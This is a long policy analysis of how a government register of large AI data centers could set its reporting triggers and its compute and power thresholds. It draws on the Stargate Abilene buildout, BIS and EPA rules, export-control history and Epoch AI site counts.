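| January 2025 | OpenAI announces the Stargate project | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle begins delivering racks | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
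| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| September 10, 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 (estimated) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The announcement came about eight months after land clearing, so an agency that waited for it would have missed the start of the project. The first building took another eight months to become fully operational. Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings, but Epoch AI estimates about 21 months, based on the pace of the earlier ones.

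At 8-bit precision, Building 1 alone has two and a half times the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. If Oracle installed the chips at a steady rate from mid-June, the building would have crossed the threshold in late July, two months before it was complete. If the duty to register began only when a building was finished, there would have been enough time for a training run of 10²⁶ operations before registration.

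"Operational" also needs a definition. Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025 that the two-building first phase was live. Satellite images from four days earlier still showed trucks and construction equipment around the second building, and Epoch AI dates the start of that building's operation to late December. Oracle used another phrase a year later, telling investors that six buildings had been "delivered to the customer". A rule could avoid this ambiguity by using the day when the accelerators installed and connected to power first exceed the threshold.

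Forecast dates for the site have slipped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI later moved its dates for the third and fourth buildings from April 1 to late May, and for the last two from July to November. If total power is 1.3 times IT power, as is typical, the site passed 1 gigawatt only with those last two buildings, four months late.

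Outsiders made these forecasts, and an owner should be able to predict its own schedule more accurately. Delays also do little harm in an advance-notice system, because they only give the agency more time. Fast projects are a bigger problem. Epoch AI found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt, so a yearly report could miss most of the construction at the fastest sites.

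### The calendar in the 2024 proposal

Under the rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024, companies would have sent notices on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each covering activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days, with extensions available, to answer any follow-up questions.

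Because the six-month periods overlap, BIS would have had between three and six months' warning of any cluster planned far enough ahead. It could have had no warning of a quick purchase. If a company decided on April 16 to buy an existing cluster and took possession on July 1, its first notice would have been due on July 15, and its answers in mid-August at the earliest. A cluster at the threshold could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations by then. Requiring an extra notice within a few days of any unplanned purchase would remove most of that delay.

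The proposal is less clear about construction because it doesn't specify when the development of a cluster starts. Had the rule existed, a notice for Abilene would have been due in January 2024 if development starts with land clearing, or in April 2025 if the six months count back from the day the chips cross the threshold. A drafter can remove this 15-month difference by specifying which event to forecast.

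### The start of construction in air law

Air regulators need to define exactly when construction starts because a company may not begin building a major source of pollution without a permit. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) traces the rule to 1978, when EPA allowed companies to plan, order equipment, clear and grade land, and store materials before getting a permit. It prohibited permanent work such as foundations, paving and underground pipes. A 1980 regulation turned this policy into the definition of "begin actual construction" that still applies.

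EPA worried that a half-built plant would put pressure on regulators to approve it. In 1978 it wanted to avoid a "white elephant", and it later warned about companies putting "equity in the ground". EPA has since changed its mind, and in September 2025 it told regulators in Maricopa County, Arizona, that they could let the chipmaker TSMC build the core and shell of a factory before it had an air permit, as long as the work included no polluting equipment or foundations for it.

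The proposed rule of May 2026 would extend that approach nationwide. Companies could build walls, roofs and concrete pads without a permit, unless those parts were specifically configured for polluting equipment. EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act regulates construction of things that pollute, and that the cost of other work is irrelevant. The National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026), written after a separate EPA rule came out in late September, still lists the change as a proposal. It notes that data center developers could start more construction while waiting for a permit.

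The concern about half-built plants hardly applies to registration, because the agency can't refuse permission, which leaves no decision for the owner's investment to influence. The older, stricter line is therefore more attractive for a register than for a permit. Foundations are visible from above, and filing a notice too early is little burden to the owner. A computing version of EPA's proposal would require registration only once the owner installed something specific to accelerators, such as cooling pipes for their racks. Inspectors would then have to judge what each pipe was for, and EPA expects states to decide difficult cases individually.

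Another definition in air pollution law suits chip orders better. Under it, a company can "commence" construction before work starts on site by signing binding contracts that it can't cancel without substantial loss. A register could apply the same test to accelerators, counting firm orders but not options or letters of intent. The owner would also have to say where it planned to install the chips, since the order may name only the company.

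### The example campus over time

Suppose the owner of the example campus requests a grid connection for all four neighboring buildings in January 2025, and the rule treats the buildings as one site. They open on the first day of January 2027, July 2027, January 2028 and July 2028, each with 30,000 H100s already installed. As before, the second building takes the site past both 50 MW and 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, and the fourth takes it past 10²⁰ at 16 bits.

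| Basis for the duty | 50 MW of connected load | 10²⁰ OP/s at 8 bits | 10²⁰ OP/s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | January 2025 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Six-month forecast, on BIS's dates | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Installed capacity | July 2027 | July 2027 | July 2028 |

The registration date for the same campus could therefore vary by three and a half years. Planned capacity gives the same date for every threshold, but the two computing figures in that row are guesses. In January 2025 the owner may know only that it wants 120 MW of IT load, so the agency would have to assume about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the owner then cancels the last two buildings, the site never crosses the 16-bit threshold and its registration was unnecessary. An owner could also request power for each building separately, which raises the same problem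 as dividing a project.

Using installed capacity avoids these errors, but the agency learns of the site only on the day it becomes capable of a large training run. The six-month forecast is the best single basis of the three. Six months ahead, the owner has probably ordered its chips, so it can report their models and quantities, and the agency can check these against the supplier's records. The agency should penalize owners for failing to file, but not for honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

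A government that wants more warning could ask for a one-page notice with the grid request and full registration six months before the site crosses the threshold. The owner would then confirm the actual date and chip count. If capacity is measured at 8-bit precision, the owner would make three filings over two and a half years, which is a small burden for a project costing billions of dollars.

### Expansion and replacement

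Once a site is registered, the rule must specify which changes need a new report. Grid planners use the term "qualified change" for a change to a connected site that they need to study. Under the draft standards that Meier summarizes, each regional planning coordinator would define the term and publish its definition. Utilities would set procedures for notice of these changes, and planners would study the changes as they study new connections. Owners would update their data after a qualified change and after commissioning, without waiting for the regular 13-month update. According to Climate Solutions Law, NERC had already told registered companies in its May alert to update their definitions.

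Letting each region set the definition suits the grid, because an extra 20 MW of demand may matter on one line and not on another. Computing capacity matters equally wherever it is, so an AI register could use one number, such as a 25% increase in peak operations per second since the last report. Every expansion at Abilene after Building 1 would have required an update, because the smallest increased capacity by a third.

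Periodic updates alone would be too slow. If Abilene had registered with Building 1 in September 2025 and updated its entry 13 months later, the register would have shown 103 MW until late October 2026, even though the site had 618 MW by then. The last two buildings, estimated to have opened days later, would not have appeared on the register until November 2027. Smaller sites can grow even faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that Anthropic's Lake Mariner site grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents in a single step on October 31, 2026.

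Replacing chips can take a site over a threshold without any construction. The fifth building of the example campus has 30 MW of IT load and a peak of 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8 bits. Epoch AI's projection for Shackelford implies about 2,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Refitting the building to match would raise its peak to 1.5 × 10²⁰, above the threshold, on the same power supply. The refit would not trigger a duty tied to construction, a grid request or first power. BIS's wording probably covers a refit, since the owner would be acquiring or developing a cluster above the threshold, but a rule should mention replacement explicitly.

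Outsiders would struggle to notice that a facility's chips had been replaced. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its view of which chips were inside, while its power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW. Nobody had replaced the chips, but a real replacement could also change computing capacity this much with little change in power. To detect it, the agency would need purchase records or a report from the owner.

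### Leaving the register

Under BIS's proposal, a company with nothing new to report would have confirmed this for seven consecutive quarters, or 21 months, and could then have stopped reporting until it had new activity. The burden is trivial, but the test is wrong for a register of clusters because running a finished cluster didn't clearly count as activity. An owner that completed its only cluster in November 2026 could have sent its last confirmation in October 2028 with every chip still working. The regulation should have made the end of reporting depend on the state of the hardware.

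Under air law, EPA used to treat some idle plants as permanently closed, so they needed a new permit to restart. The National Law Review reports that EPA ended this policy in September 2025, and a restart now needs a permit only if it involves a major modification. An idle cluster is simpler to deal with because its peak capacity is unchanged while the chips remain in the building. It should stay on the register, and the owner would then have nothing to file to restart it.

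A site that falls slightly below the threshold shouldn't leave the register immediately. One with 50,600 H100s would drop below 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits if 200 of them failed, and return when the owner replaced them. On the example campus, emptying one of the first two buildings for a refit would halve the site's capacity for a few months, just before a large increase. The rule could let a site leave once it has stayed below 80% of the threshold for a year, or sooner if the owner proves that it has sold or scrapped the chips. An owner that sold them should name the buyer, who may now have to register.

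## Keeping thresholds current as hardware improves

Data center owners keep adding and replacing chips, so a fixed threshold covers a different range of sites each year. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which was close to the capacity of the world's largest AI system at the time. Three years later, that threshold was about 3% of the largest system's capacity.

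The 2023 comparison is an estimate based on a trend. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's ten fastest when they began running, between 2019 and early 2025, they found that peak 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s, with a combined 8-bit peak of 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Applying the same growth rate backward from Colossus gives about 1.1 × 10²⁰ for the leader in October 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in late 2026, 1.475 million H100-equivalents, comes to 2.9 × 10²¹.

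### How fixed thresholds drift

More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to this growth. The number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. The systems' power needs doubled every year, while their performance per watt grew by a factor of only 1.34. The table applies these rates to three thresholds that start out equivalent, at 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load.

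| Fixed threshold | What drifts | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ OP/s | Smallest IT load that reaches it | 50 MW | 28 MW | 12 MW |
| 50 MW of IT load | Peak OP/s possible just below it | 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 50,500 chips of any model | Peak OP/s possible just below it | 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²¹ |

As hardware improves, a fixed threshold in operations per second covers smaller and smaller sites, while one in megawatts lets more and more computing stay below it. A threshold based on the number of chips lets even more computing stay below it, because newer chips get part of their speed by drawing more power. If the chips are counted in H100-equivalents instead, the threshold behaves like one in operations per second and covers smaller sites over time.

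The rates describe leading systems, whose owners buy the newest chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a slower rate for AI chips in general, with 16-bit speed growing 1.38 times a year. At that rate, 50,500 chips would reach about 5 × 10²⁰ after five years, half the figure in the table. The largest sites, however, may have grown faster than the trend. If the leading system had grown 2.5 times a year, it would have had about 920,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 is 60% higher. Two systems are weak evidence that the trend has changed, but the gap is a good reason not to write a growth rate into law.

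Power thresholds also fall behind the largest sites. In March 2025, a 50 MW threshold was a sixth of the 300 MW that Colossus needed. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW, or 180 times the threshold. They note that no existing industrial facility uses that much power.

### The export-control precedent

US officials have been raising a performance threshold for computer exports since the 1990s. They first used composite theoretical performance (CTP), which rates a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a license to send a computer above the limit to countries such as China, India and Russia. According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), presidents revised the limits seven times between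 1993 and January 2002. The revisions raised the limits nearly a thousandfold in total, or by a factor of about 2.4 per year, which is close to the growth rate of leading AI systems two decades later.

A defense act passed in 1997 slowed increases to the limit by requiring the president to justify each one to Congress and then wait. The president sent a report on July 26, 1999, and a new limit for military users took effect 180 days later (Federal Register, 1999). The rule described computers at or below that limit as "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available.

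The administration had also promised that July to review its policy every six months, and the waiting period lasted about as long. The president reported to Congress on August 30, 2000, so exporters had to keep giving advance notice of some sales below the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS until February 26, 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). By then he had already announced the next limit, three times as high, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report. Bureau of Export Administration (2002) more than doubled the limit again fourteen months later.

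By that time, government and industry officials no longer considered MTOPS a valid measure. Commerce told GAO that replacing it would require a change in the law, and the replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), arrived only in April 2006. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts 64-bit operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 for other processors. According to the Federal Register, CTP had also counted operations on shorter numbers, which overstated some computers' scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

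Most later increases began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2017) made one, and the trade newsletter WTTL (2018) called them an annual practice. The increase in the Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) was the largest of the three.

| In effect | Old limit | New limit | Source |
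|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000, military users | 2,000 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS | Federal Register |
| October 13, 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | Bureau of Export Administration |
| Announced January 2001 | 28,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS | *High Performance Computers* |
| March 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | Bureau of Export Administration |
| April 24, 2006 | 190,000 MTOPS | 0.75 WT | Federal Register |
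| September 25, 2017 | 12.5 WT | 16 WT | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2018 | 16 WT | 29 WT | WTTL |
| March 14, 2023 | 29 WT | 70 WT | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The APP limit rose 93-fold in seventeen years, or only about 30% a year, because officials were keeping it in line with ordinary commercial servers rather than the fastest machines. In 2023 they raised the limit because servers with 32 processors were about to exceed it, and they chose 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth". BIS expected no change in the number of license applications.

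International agreement slowed the process. Wassenaar members agreed on a threshold of 70 WT in December 2021, fifteen months before it applied in the United States. The waiting period, which had fallen to 60 days, accounted for only two of those months.

While raising the main limit, officials also "repeatedly overlooked" a separate figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on license processing times, according to the Federal Register. A registration rule should state its threshold in one place and refer to it everywhere else.

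### What the auditors found

The 1997 act required each justification to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the justification for 190,000 MTOPS addressed all three inadequately.

The president's report predicted that by early 2002 ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to the new limit. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from industry, and a letter from a coalition of computer exporters had prompted the increase. Commerce did no formal study of foreign supply. The old limit also didn't seem to be much of a burden, since Commerce received only 16 license applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them.

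GAO found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials said the choice of limit depended on the market and on what the government thought it could control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had already found that the previous increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was inadequately justified.

Commerce rejected the 2002 findings. The State Department conceded some gaps but argued that the controls no longer worked because buyers could link smaller computers together. GAO cited a Defense Department analysis that found such clusters less capable than a single large machine. State's argument looked stronger by 2006, when officials set the APP limit partly in response to Chinese clusters, built from ordinary parts, that ranked among the world's fastest computers. GAO had shown that the earlier increase was premature and poorly supported,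 but not that the limit should have stayed where it was.

Export limits have to rise as computers become common, mainly because a license requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same computer elsewhere. This reason doesn't apply to a register of data centers, which still works when the chips are common, although it becomes longer. The export history is therefore good evidence that a threshold needs regular review, but weak evidence that a registration threshold has to rise.

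### Ways to update a threshold

The simplest method is to leave updates to an agency. The Biden Administration's order told Commerce to update its definition "as needed on a regular basis". BIS's unfinished proposal of September 2024 would have changed much of the definition but kept the 10²⁰ threshold, although the leading systems had probably more than doubled in capacity since the order. But agencies can also act quickly. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), BIS replaced technical limits for advanced chips that it had set only a year earlier. Discretion suits unpredictable changes, such as a new number format, but it also lets an agency do nothing without giving a reason.

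A scheduled review requires the agency to decide whether to change the threshold. The six-month reviews led to increases in August 2000 and January 2001, but the next increase came a year later. An annual review is probably frequent enough for a register if the agency has to publish its data and reasons, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged.

A formula can keep a power threshold at a constant amount of computing:

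P₁ = P₀ × (e₀ ÷ e₁)

Here P₀ is the old threshold and P₁ is the new one, both in megawatts of connected load, and e₀ and e₁ are the H100-equivalents per megawatt of total power at the two dates. The threshold halves if efficiency doubles.

Figures from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of the formula, starting from a threshold of 50 MW in March 2025. Colossus then had about 667 H100-equivalents per megawatt, if its 300 MW covers the whole facility. By November 2026, Abilene had about 950, assuming that total power is 1.3 times IT power. The formula lowers the threshold to 35 MW, so a site at the threshold has about 33,000 H100-equivalents on both dates. Without the update, a 50 MW site could have had nearly 48,000. A law that assumed the long-term growth rate of 1.34 times a year would have lowered the threshold to 31 MW, slightly lower than needed.

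The formula's result depends heavily on which site's efficiency is used. Using Google's Omaha site, which mixes older and newer chips, would have left the threshold at about 52 MW, while using the projected efficiency of the Shackelford campus would have lowered it to 17 MW. The rule should therefore use the most efficient chip in wide commercial use and limit how far the threshold can move in one year.

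A threshold can also be a share of the largest site's capacity. Pilz and colleagues include a system in their data only if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. A 1% cutoff would have been 2,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 and about 15,000 in late 2026. Whether an owner had to register would then depend on what a competitor built, so the agency would have to publish the current threshold. A rule based on rank, such as registering the hundred largest sites, has the same problem and requires better data. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

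The next table shows the threshold under each method after 20 months, starting from about 50,500 H100-equivalents in March 2025. The last method uses MIRI's figure that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

| Method | Threshold in November 2026, in H100-equivalents | Four buildings counted together (120,000) | Fifth building alone (30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
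| No change | 50,500 | Register | Exempt |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 233,000 | Exempt | Exempt |
| A quarter of the largest site | 369,000 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Reduction for better algorithms | 8,900 | Register | Register |

After less than two years, the highest result is more than forty times the lowest, so the update method matters at least as much as the original threshold in determining who has to register.

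Using several measures makes the rule less sensitive to drift if a site has to register when it reaches any one of them. If the fifth building's owner refitted it with the chips planned for Shackelford, it would stay below 50 MW of connected load but exceed 10²⁰ operations per second. A rule that required a site to reach both thresholds would exempt the building, and the number of such exemptions would grow as chips became more efficient.

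### Whether to raise or lower it

The argument for raising a computing threshold is that the largest sites keep growing further beyond it. At the rates in the first table, a site with 12 MW of IT load would reach 10²⁰ operations per second within five years. By then, if growth continued at 2.5 times a year, the largest system would have nearly a hundred times its present capacity. If the threshold stayed the same, an agency looking for the sites where companies train the most advanced models would spend more and more of its time on sites with too little capacity to compete with them.

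The main argument for holding the threshold steady or lowering it is that algorithms are improving. If MIRI's figure for algorithmic progress held from October 2023 to October 2026, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the start of that period would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ at the end. A cluster of 2,200 H100s, with an IT load of only about 2 MW, could train it in a month at 40% utilization. Raising the threshold as the largest sites grow would therefore increase it while the hardware needed to train a model of fixed ability decreases.

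The debate over computer export limits included a similar argument. A 2001 study by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which GAO cites, concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The export limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS a few months later, although faster commercial servers had not made a 10,000-MTOPS computer any less useful for designing a weapon.

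MIRI's halving time is an average, however, and future improvements may be slower or may work best on large systems. The argument also assumes that the government will still care about models of the same ability. If models at the 2023 level do little harm, there is no reason to extend registration to 2 MW sites to cover them. Safety tests, unlike figures on chip efficiency, can help determine how harmful those models are.

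The two sides disagree mostly because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold for finding the leading developers should rise as the largest sites grow, while one for finding every site that could train a model of a certain ability should fall as algorithms improve. At present rates the two adjustments happen to nearly cancel, because the first multiplies the threshold by 2.5 a year and the second divides it by about 2.8. A fixed threshold of 10²⁰ is therefore a defensible compromise for a few years.

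Two tiers would serve both purposes better. The threshold for full registration could rise after each annual review, while the threshold for the short notice stayed at 10¹⁹ operations per second. Sites that dropped out of the upper tier would still send a notice, so the agency wouldn't lose track of them. The agency could lower either threshold if tests showed that smaller training runs were producing dangerous models.

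Any reduction in the threshold would give new duties to owners who had changed nothing at their data centers. If owners have to forecast their capacity six months ahead, the agency should publish a new threshold more than six months before it applies. Otherwise, some forecasts would already be late when the threshold was published.

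## How many facilities each threshold would catch

In its proposed rule of September 2024, published in the Federal Register, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters at the time. The estimate combines the two thresholds, so the number of companies over the cluster threshold alone could be lower. It also counts companies rather than clusters, and one company can own many clusters.

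BIS didn't explain the range, but the threshold's unspecified numerical precision could account for part of it. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16 bits. Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centers puts Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and Colossus 1 at 100,000 in early September. Both were well above the threshold at 8 bits, but at 16 bits even Colossus 1, then the largest known AI data center, was 1% short. A company could still have qualified by joining several sites with a fast network, because the proposal had dropped the single-data-center condition.

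### What the databases count

Public data now allow a more detailed estimate, but the sources count different things. Epoch AI's site database counts a campus or a single building as one entry, whether or not the buildings on a campus share a network. The older data that Pilz and colleagues used count clusters, so one campus could appear several times. Those data come mainly from company disclosures and media reports. Grid registers such as PJM's count large loads at one location, whatever the electricity is used for.

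Even within the site database, an entry may cover only part of a building or one company's share of a campus. Globaia (2026), which republished the data in September, includes about 12,400 chips that SpaceXAI runs in part of a shared building in Atlanta. At Lake Mariner in New York State, Core42 and Anthropic have separate entries. Core42's lists 72,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's. The campus also had 245 MW of Bitcoin mining capacity in September 2025, so a grid register might record one very large load where the AI database lists two data centers.

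According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site generally needs about 100 MW of planned IT power to be included in the database, though the bar is lower outside the United States. Epoch AI also concentrates on sites that began operating in 2024 or later. The database is therefore a poor guide to how many US sites lie between 50 and 100 MW, the range where the choice between the grid thresholds matters most.

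Epoch AI estimates many sites' power from the size and number of cooling units in satellite images, but this method leaves another gap because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. If the chips are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying at the time and calculates the site's computing capacity from its power, so an error in the power estimate carries over into the computing estimate.

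### Sites above each threshold

In late November 2026 the database covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Some of the 99 are still under construction.

The table classifies 29 operating sites from the database: seven of the largest, the first fifteen in Globaia's copy (mostly small), and seven others. Most of the figures date from September to November 2026. The range shows how the count would change if every estimate near a threshold were wrong by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within that factor about 80% of the time, and the table applies the same factor to computing capacity.

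| Threshold | Sites that reach it | Range | In the US | Identified chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,500 H100-equivalents | 23 | 19–26 | 18 | 10 |
| 101,000 H100-equivalents | 12 | 11–18 | 11 | 6 |
| 50 MW of IT load | 24 | 21–27 | 18 | 11 |
| 100 MW of IT load | 17 | 14–21 | 12 | 8 |

These are minimum counts for the database. The other 70 sites total about 7,800 MW, an average of 111 MW each, even if unfinished sites count as zero. None of them is larger than the fifth-largest site, which has 636 MW, so at least eight must have 50 MW or more. The minimum count at the 50 MW threshold is therefore 32 sites, and the real number is probably much higher.

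Eleven of the 23 sites that reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision would fall below that threshold at 16-bit, assuming their chips slow down as much as an H100 does. The eleven include two of the three Meta sites that had 90,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in Globaia's September data. The third, Los Lunas in New Mexico, has since grown to 134,000 and would still qualify.

Applying a 50 MW threshold to connected load, as NERC's draft does, would raise the number of sites caught from 24 to 27. This estimate uses Epoch AI's usual ratios of total to IT power, which are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Only the Atlanta entry and a 28 MW CoreWeave site in Georgia would stay below the threshold.

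Thresholds of 50,500 H100-equivalents and 50 MW of IT load would catch similar numbers of facilities, but not all the same ones. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, would exceed only the power threshold. It has 169 MW of IT power, but its estimated 213,000 Nvidia H20s equal only 32,000 H100s because Nvidia limited the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules. CoreWeave's site in Norway would exceed only the computing threshold, with 51,000 H100-equivalents and 42 MW.

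### Planned capacity and the next year

A rule based on planned capacity would cover more of the database. Globaia appears to list sites from smallest to largest by computing capacity at full size. Five would have fewer than 50,500 H100-equivalents, and ten more would have between 50,500 and 101,000. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 sites on August 4 and 86 by September 16. If Globaia's order holds throughout, about 70 to 81 sites would eventually pass the lower threshold and 60 to 71 would pass the higher one.

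The sites left out have little of the listed computing capacity. On September 1, the five smallest held about 167,000 of the database's 13.9 million H100-equivalents, or 1.2%, and all fifteen held 7%. Based on planned capacity, a threshold of 50,500 would therefore cover about 99% of listed computing, and one of 101,000 would cover about 93%. These percentages overstate both thresholds' coverage because the database omits most small sites.

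Globaia's totals rise from 13.9 million H100-equivalents in September 2026 to 43.4 million a year later, and IT power rises from 13.3 to 27.9 gigawatts. The figures are approximate because Globaia spreads each site's growth evenly between known or projected dates. The number of registered sites should grow more slowly than their capacity, since much of the growth will be at sites that already exceed every threshold. New Carlisle, Amazon's site in Indiana for Anthropic, is due to expand from 1,037 to 1,925 MW by 2028, but it would still count as one site.

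The database can't show every site that will cross a threshold within a year. Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction has started, and some companies can start and open a site within twelve months. Existing sites can also grow unexpectedly. Globaia's September copy projected no further growth at Los Lunas, which then expanded by about a third in October and passed 101,000 H100-equivalents.

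### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Some sites cross a threshold only under certain definitions. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. Its three operating AI buildings are in two zones. Building 1, in the western zone, has about 19,000 H100-equivalents, and Buildings 4 and 5, in the southern zone, have about 22,000 and 40,000. Another building in the western zone should bring the campus total to 104,000 in late December 2026.

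| What the rule counts | Largest total in H100-equivalents | 10²⁰ OP/s at 8 bits? | 10²⁰ OP/s at 16 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each building | 40,000 | No | No |
| Each zone | 62,000 | Yes | No |
| The whole campus | 81,000 | Yes | No |
| The whole campus after the expected opening | 104,000 | Yes | Yes |

The 16-bit results assume that Huawei's chips lose half their speed at that precision, as the H100 does. A network test could produce any of the totals in the table, depending on which buildings Huawei has connected. At a threshold of 50 MW of IT load, Building 5 would qualify alone because it has about 83 MW, while the other two would qualify only as part of a larger site.

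The campus also has a north zone without the cooling capacity that AI equipment usually needs. Epoch AI leaves that zone out of its estimates, but a grid regulator adding up all electricity use at one location would include it.

If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the campus could have anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. It would exceed the 8-bit threshold anywhere in that range, and the 16-bit threshold at the high end. On November 6, Epoch AI reduced its estimate for the campus from 89,000 to 81,000 and its projection for the finished site from 168,000 to 141,000. Neither change moved the campus across a threshold.

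The same day's revision of the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site, which now includes 84,000 H20s, nearly did. The site's estimated capacity is 53,000 H100-equivalents, only 5% above the 8-bit threshold. An agency could use such an estimate to decide whom to ask for information, but it would need a chip inventory to show that the owner had to register.

### Sites missing from the counts

The database has grown partly because Epoch AI keeps finding sites that already exist. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2025, it covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Globaia's September 2026 copy gives about 5.8 million for November 2025. Revised estimates and the way Globaia fills in dates may explain some of the increase, but most of it probably comes from sites that Epoch AI added later. The count for late 2026 is likely to rise over the next year too.

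The unlisted computing capacity sets a rough ceiling on the number of missing sites. In September, the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the listed sites had 13.9 million H100-equivalents, the world had about 32 million, of which 18 million were unlisted. That is enough for at most 350 more sites of 50,500 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI's range for its December coverage, 30% to 79%, would put the ceiling between about 70 and 640. The number of missing sites above the threshold must be lower, perhaps much lower, because some of the unlisted capacity is in smaller facilities and some is in very large ones.

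A count of all large data centers gives a much higher number. The Vanguard USA reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 US hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies usually run, used about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, an average of 23 MW each. If they drew 60% to 80% of their capacity, the average facility had a capacity of 29 to 39 MW. Many of the 403 would probably fall below a 50 MW threshold if a rule counted them separately, but neighboring ones might pass it together. The estimate also includes facilities that do mostly ordinary computing.

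NERC's estimates also suggest that a power-based register would have many entries that Epoch AI's database doesn't. Only two of the 21 US sites in the sample of 29 have a connected load between 50 and 75 MW, while NERC's figures suggest 57 to 85 sites in that range. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because NERC's figures include ordinary data centers and expected ones. Demand forecasts don't give a count of sites either. PJM expects data centers to add 30 gigawatts to its peak load between 2024 and 2030, which could mean 600 sites of 50 MW or 30 sites of 1 gigawatt.

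The undercount is probably worst in China. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large data centers there in 2023. Most of them may do little AI work, but Epoch AI's database has only 99 sites worldwide. Chinese permits are also harder to find online, and some substations are inside buildings, so they don't show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's older database has more records of Chinese clusters, but they are kept private to protect sources and don't appear in any public count.

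Sites that companies don't announce are hard to find in any country. A 200 MW campus needs a substation and rows of generators and will usually have permits on file, but a tenant with 20 MW in a shared building may have none in its own name. Epoch AI learned about SpaceXAI's chips in Atlanta from a news report based on documents the company had submitted to a local development authority. It couldn't have identified them from the building's cooling equipment, which other tenants also use.
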